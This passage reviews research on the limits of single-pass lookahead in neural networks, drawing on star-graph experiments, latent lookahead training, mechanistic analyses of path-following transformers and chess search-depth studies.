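Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs, which have a source node at the centre and several branches of equal length. The input lists the edges in random order, each as a pair of numbered nodes, then gives the source and a target at the end of one branch. The network must immediately reply with the first node on the path from the source to the target.

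Suppose the edges are 1–8, 7–2, 5–1, 9–4, 7–5 and 2–9, the source is 7 and the target is 8. Node 8 connects to 1, 1 to 5, and 5 to 7, so the answer is 5. Nothing near the source distinguishes node 5 from node 2, so a network can beat guessing only by following a whole branch. Each branch has three nodes after the source, so this is a three-step problem.

Xu and colleagues trained each network on graphs of a single depth and corrected only its final answer. They counted a depth as learned if the network did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of branches:

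| Network | Graphs used for training | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

The last five are large language models already trained on huge amounts of text. OpenAI doesn't let the public train GPT-5.4 further, so Xu and colleagues put three solved examples in its prompt instead. With its written reasoning switched off, it reached seven steps. They didn't test newer models, which may reach further.

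Lookahead was therefore short even though the input contained every transition. The failure also looks too abrupt for compounding error. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored at least 0.96 on five-step graphs for four of the five branch counts, but close to zero on all six-step graphs. If it had misread a constant share of edges, a score of 0.98 at five steps would have fallen only to about 0.976 at six.

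GPT-5.4's average declined more gradually, from 0.99 at four steps to 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six, but still much more steeply than it would with a constant error rate.

### Why training may not find deeper strategies

In a five-step star graph, a network that can trace the branch back only three steps can't identify the correct node, so its answer is no better than a guess. Training therefore does little to strengthen those three steps, although the network would need them to reach the fifth.

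The small transformer first learned to answer with some neighbour of the source, the best guess available without lookahead. On three-step graphs with up to five branches, its accuracy on new graphs then jumped to almost 100 per cent. On four-step graphs, this jump never came, and the model memorised its training examples instead.

The best evidence that training was the obstacle is that networks could carry out more steps than they could learn directly. Language models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step graphs never did better than guessing, but a model trained on five-step graphs learned a strategy that also worked, with declining accuracy, on graphs of up to eight steps.

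Success at five steps also varied erratically with the number of branches. Qwen3-32B learned graphs with four or five branches but not those with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o learned all of these except the graphs with four. A fixed limit on the number of steps would not produce such gaps, but a training process that only sometimes finds the strategy might.

Networks also seem to face a separate limit on carrying out a strategy they have learned. When Xu and colleagues tested trained models beyond their training depth, many wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far from the source. Such nodes made up 95 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model seems to have traced the right path back from the target but stopped too soon, which is a different kind of error from the one in Sokoban, where a box passes through an obstacle.

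Xu and colleagues also trained networks to write out the path from the target back to the source before answering. The language models then solved 20-step graphs, the longest tested, after about 20 training updates. The small transformer also solved most of these graphs but failed on those with ten branches. Training on the written path corrects the network at every step, but the network can also use each node it writes as input for the next, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal.

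Theory gives some support to the idea that written steps make such tasks easy to learn. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees by writing out its steps, and that what it learns carries over to new trees.

### Training on shallow and deep problems together

A network can look much further ahead in a single pass if its training includes easier problems. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers to choose the next step towards a goal in graphs with one-way edges. They built the graphs so that shortcuts wouldn't work, and included every lookahead depth up to 20 equally often. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these graphs was almost perfect at every depth. Xu and colleagues describe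 the result as near-perfect planning for at least 15 steps.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of problem depths. A network that has learned to follow three edges can follow four by repeating the same computation once more, so training on short problems helps it learn each stage of the longer ones.

But the two experiments also differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues used nearly 9,000 times as many distinct graphs as Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer. Their network could also pass information between all parts of the input in both directions, while Xu and colleagues' could pass it only forwards. A cleaner comparison would be to train the same network on the same number of star graphs, once at a single depth and once at mixed depths.

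Saparov and colleagues varied the mix of training problems while keeping the network the same. When they generated graphs at random, most required only one or two steps of lookahead, and problems became exponentially rarer with depth. A network trained on these graphs had low accuracy at depths such as five, although its training included some examples at those depths. A network trained evenly on depths up to 12 could also handle depths 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

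These results suggest one reason why chess and Sokoban networks might differ. If few positions in Leela's training games depend on a line of nine or eleven plies, its training resembles training on the random graphs, even though its training target comes from a search. In Sokoban, the agent earns a point for every box it puts on a target, so it can earn reward from short routes before it has learned long ones. There is no direct evidence for either claim, because the graph experiments used much simpler tasks.

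Even with a good mix of depths, an eight-layer network became less likely to learn the task as Saparov and colleagues increased the size of the graphs. They ran the training 14 times at each size, and almost none of the runs on the largest graphs succeeded. Networks with more parameters did no better on graphs of a fixed size. Letting the network write out a search, including its dead ends, made the task easier, but the network still struggled on larger graphs.

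In those experiments, difficulty grew with both the size of the graph and the depth of the lookahead. Size seems to matter less in star graphs. GPT-4o learned three-step graphs with ten branches, which have 31 nodes, but couldn't learn a six-step graph with two branches, which has only 13.

### Rewarding lookahead directly

If a weak training signal limits lookahead, a stronger signal should extend it in the same network. Xu and colleagues tested this by training their eight-layer transformer to write out the whole path back from the target, then removing the written steps one at a time until it had to answer immediately.

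On graphs with two branches, the better signal raised the greatest depth the network could solve from three steps to six. The number of layers had not changed, and the input had listed every edge from the start, so neither can explain the improvement. On graphs with three or more branches, the network still failed beyond three steps because it was too small for the better signal to help.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) changed both the training signal and the amount of computation. Its method, latent lookahead, feeds a network's activations back into its input several times before the network answers. Training corrects each extra step against a later part of the solution, so the network has to predict further ahead before it chooses the next symbol.

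In a Sudoku, for example, the row and column rules might allow either a 1 or a 3 in the first empty cell. If a later cell can only be a 3, the first may have to be a 1. A network that has begun to predict the later cell can use that prediction when it fills in the first.

Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on four tasks and compared latent lookahead with two alternatives. One was ordinary training, and the other added the same number of blank "pause" symbols to the input, which gave the network extra room to compute but no instruction to predict the future. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

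| Task | Ordinary training | Pause symbols | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| Finding which node a graph connects to | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

For the full-sized Sudoku, the introduction to *Thinking into the Future* gives the improvement as 15 to 35 per cent.

The pause symbols can all go through the network at once, while latent lookahead feeds each step into the next. The comparison in the table therefore doesn't separate the effect of a better training signal from that of more sequential computation. To separate the two, Noci and colleagues tested a version with the same number of repeated passes but no correction of the intermediate steps. It did better than ordinary training on both Sudoku tasks, and adding the corrections improved it further, so both the extra computation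 and the training signal seem to matter.

Adding layers helped less than adding latent steps. On the small Sudokus, a 32-layer network with ordinary training solved 80 per cent, only two points more than a two-layer network trained the same way. A two-layer network that ran 15 latent steps, which takes roughly as much computation as 30 layers, solved 89 per cent. However, there were only 1,800 training puzzles, which may have been too few for the deeper networks.

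The evidence for the method is much weaker when it is added after a network's main training. Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to two small language models at that stage, and the results on mathematics and logic problems were mixed and roughly equal to those of ordinary training. The models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead that late in training.

### One edge per layer, and ways around it

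A network's layers run in sequence, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of steps can be when each step needs the result of the one before. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a network that follows paths through such a chain of steps. The six-layer network received the edges of a 16-node tree, along with its root and a goal node, and had to write out the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

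The network must identify which branch contains the goal before it can choose even the first step. The first layer links the two ends of every edge, so that each node's position in the input also holds the node above it. The later layers use these links to climb from the goal, one edge per layer, so six layers are enough to climb five edges.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this using pairs of trees that shared the node a given layer should reach. They replaced the layer's attention output in one tree with its output in the other. If the layer only finds that node, the replacement should make no difference. The network performed nearly as well after the replacement for paths of up to five edges.

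The network could also handle longer paths, because it climbed from several nodes at once. It stored the extra path fragments at input positions it no longer needed, such as those of commas. Suppose the path runs from A through E, B and C to the goal, G. One part of the network might climb from G through C to B while another climbs from B through E to A. Joining the two fragments at B gives the whole path, though no part of the network climbed all of it.

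When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored fragments with those from another tree, the network's choices changed little for paths of up to five edges but substantially for longer ones. The last two layers also favoured nodes with other nodes below them, a one-step rule that improves the network's guesses when it can't trace the whole path. A network that runs out of layers may therefore fall back on a heuristic without an obvious break in its behaviour.

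Joining path fragments can extend a network's reach much faster than adding single steps. In the graph networks that Saparov and colleagues studied, each node's activations hold a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer can merge two such sets, so the distance covered can double at every layer. To cover 50 edges, a network that follows one edge at a time needs 50 rounds of computation, one that works inwards from both ends needs 25, and one that doubles its reach each round needs only 6.

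*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) derives a similar limit for networks that combine facts in parallel. A network with *L* layers can solve problems of between 2ᴸ⁻¹ and (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2 steps only if the facts come in a suitable order. For six layers, the range would be 32 to 121 steps. For three layers, both bounds are 4. In the paper's experiment, a three-layer transformer solved every three-step problem, 46.1 per cent of four-step problems and 25.1 per cent of five-step problems.

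On these figures, even a modest number of layers could support very deep lookahead. But the graph tasks are unusually favourable, because every edge is available from the start and stays the same. In chess, the available moves depend on earlier moves, so a network can't work out the later part of a line in advance without assuming something about the position where that part begins. Doubling may therefore be much harder to use in chess than in a graph.

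A single box's route in Sokoban is more like a path in a fixed graph, since the walls don't move. The Sokoban agent extends such routes from both ends, and thinking steps help it when the two ends have not yet met. In those cases, the amount of sequential computation limits how much of a plan is ready before the first move.

The evidence is weaker for Leela's network. If each simulated ply took two of its 15 layers, the network would run out of layers after seven plies, which is about where the traces of future moves fade. But no independent evidence supports the figure of two layers per ply, and in the related network Maia-3, longer checkmates did not shift the computation into later layers. A better test would be to train several Leela networks that differ only in the number of layers and measure how far ahead a move can be and still affect the first move.

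A network with enough layers also may not learn to use them. Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer 16 and then 32 layers, and it still failed on four-step star graphs. Eight layers would have been enough to follow seven edges by the method Brinkmann and colleagues found.

### When a good first guess is enough

A network may also stop looking ahead at some depth because looking further rarely improves its choice of move. If its value function already ranks the available moves correctly, simulating another ply doesn't change the choice, so training doesn't strengthen that simulation. This could happen even with a perfect world model and plenty of layers.

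Designers of chess programs can measure how often searching another ply changes the preferred move, because they can set the search depth directly. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes a test in which Hyatt and Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 positions, searching each to 14 plies. Between 9 and 14 plies, each extra ply changed the preferred move in about 15 to 17 per cent of positions. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, still changed its preferred move about 15 per cent of the time at 16 plies.

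So an extra ply changed the move in roughly one position out of six, and this rate hardly fell as the search got deeper. If the same were true inside a network, looking one ply further would help only a little at every depth, and that benefit would not suddenly disappear after the seventh ply.

Changes of move also differ in how much they affect the result of the game. To measure this, Heinz had the program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself, most of them with one side searching one ply deeper than the other. As the depths rose from 5 to 12 plies, the deeper side won less often, drew more often and lost about as often. Earlier, similar experiments had found a nearly constant gain of around 200 Elo rating points per ply, but they included too few games to detect a decline.

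In a larger set of 24,000 games, the average gain from one more ply fell from 169 Elo points at 6 plies to 84 at 12. These gains correspond to expected scores of about 73 and 62 per cent against the shallower side. Except in cases of lookahead pathology, each extra ply still helped, but by less than the one before.

Guid and Bratko used three chess programs to study more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the rate at which the benefit shrinks depends on the quality of the program's evaluation function and on how good the position is for the player. Fritz 6 is also a much older kind of program than Leela, so its exact figures don't carry over to a modern network.

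Deeper search during training can also bring diminishing returns. *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (2018) used searches of different depths to train 14 versions of an evaluation function. Training with four-ply searches generally worked better than with three-ply searches for the ten weaker versions, but made almost no difference for the four strongest. Only one version was also trained with five-ply searches, and it did no better than with four. This fits the idea that better heuristics leave less for lookahead to correct, although the result concerns the search used in training, not lookahead inside the evaluation function.

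The main objection is that networks play far worse without search than with it, so their heuristics are not good enough to replace lookahead. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program whose policy network was rated 1,658 Elo on its own and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches still added 137 points. In Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the network in the program KataGo plays like a weak professional without search. That would put it about 1,657 points below ELF OpenGo, another strong program, when ELF OpenGo searches 80,000 positions per move.

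These gaps show the gain from a whole search, not from adding one ply to a network's internal lookahead. A search of 100,000 positions compares many alternatives and corrects many poor first guesses, and a network might have to learn much more computation to get even a small part of that gain. The heuristic explanation is therefore still plausible for one extra ply, though it clearly fails for search in general.

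Good general judgement isn't enough to play ladders in Go. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other has only one way to escape each time, so the sequence can zigzag across the whole board and the outcome may depend on a single stone at the far end. Beginners learn to read ladders, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that ELF OpenGo often mishandled them. Programs of its type search with the exact rules of Go, so an error in a learned model of the rules can't be the cause. The failure could have come from the network's initial guesses or from too little search of the one line that mattered.
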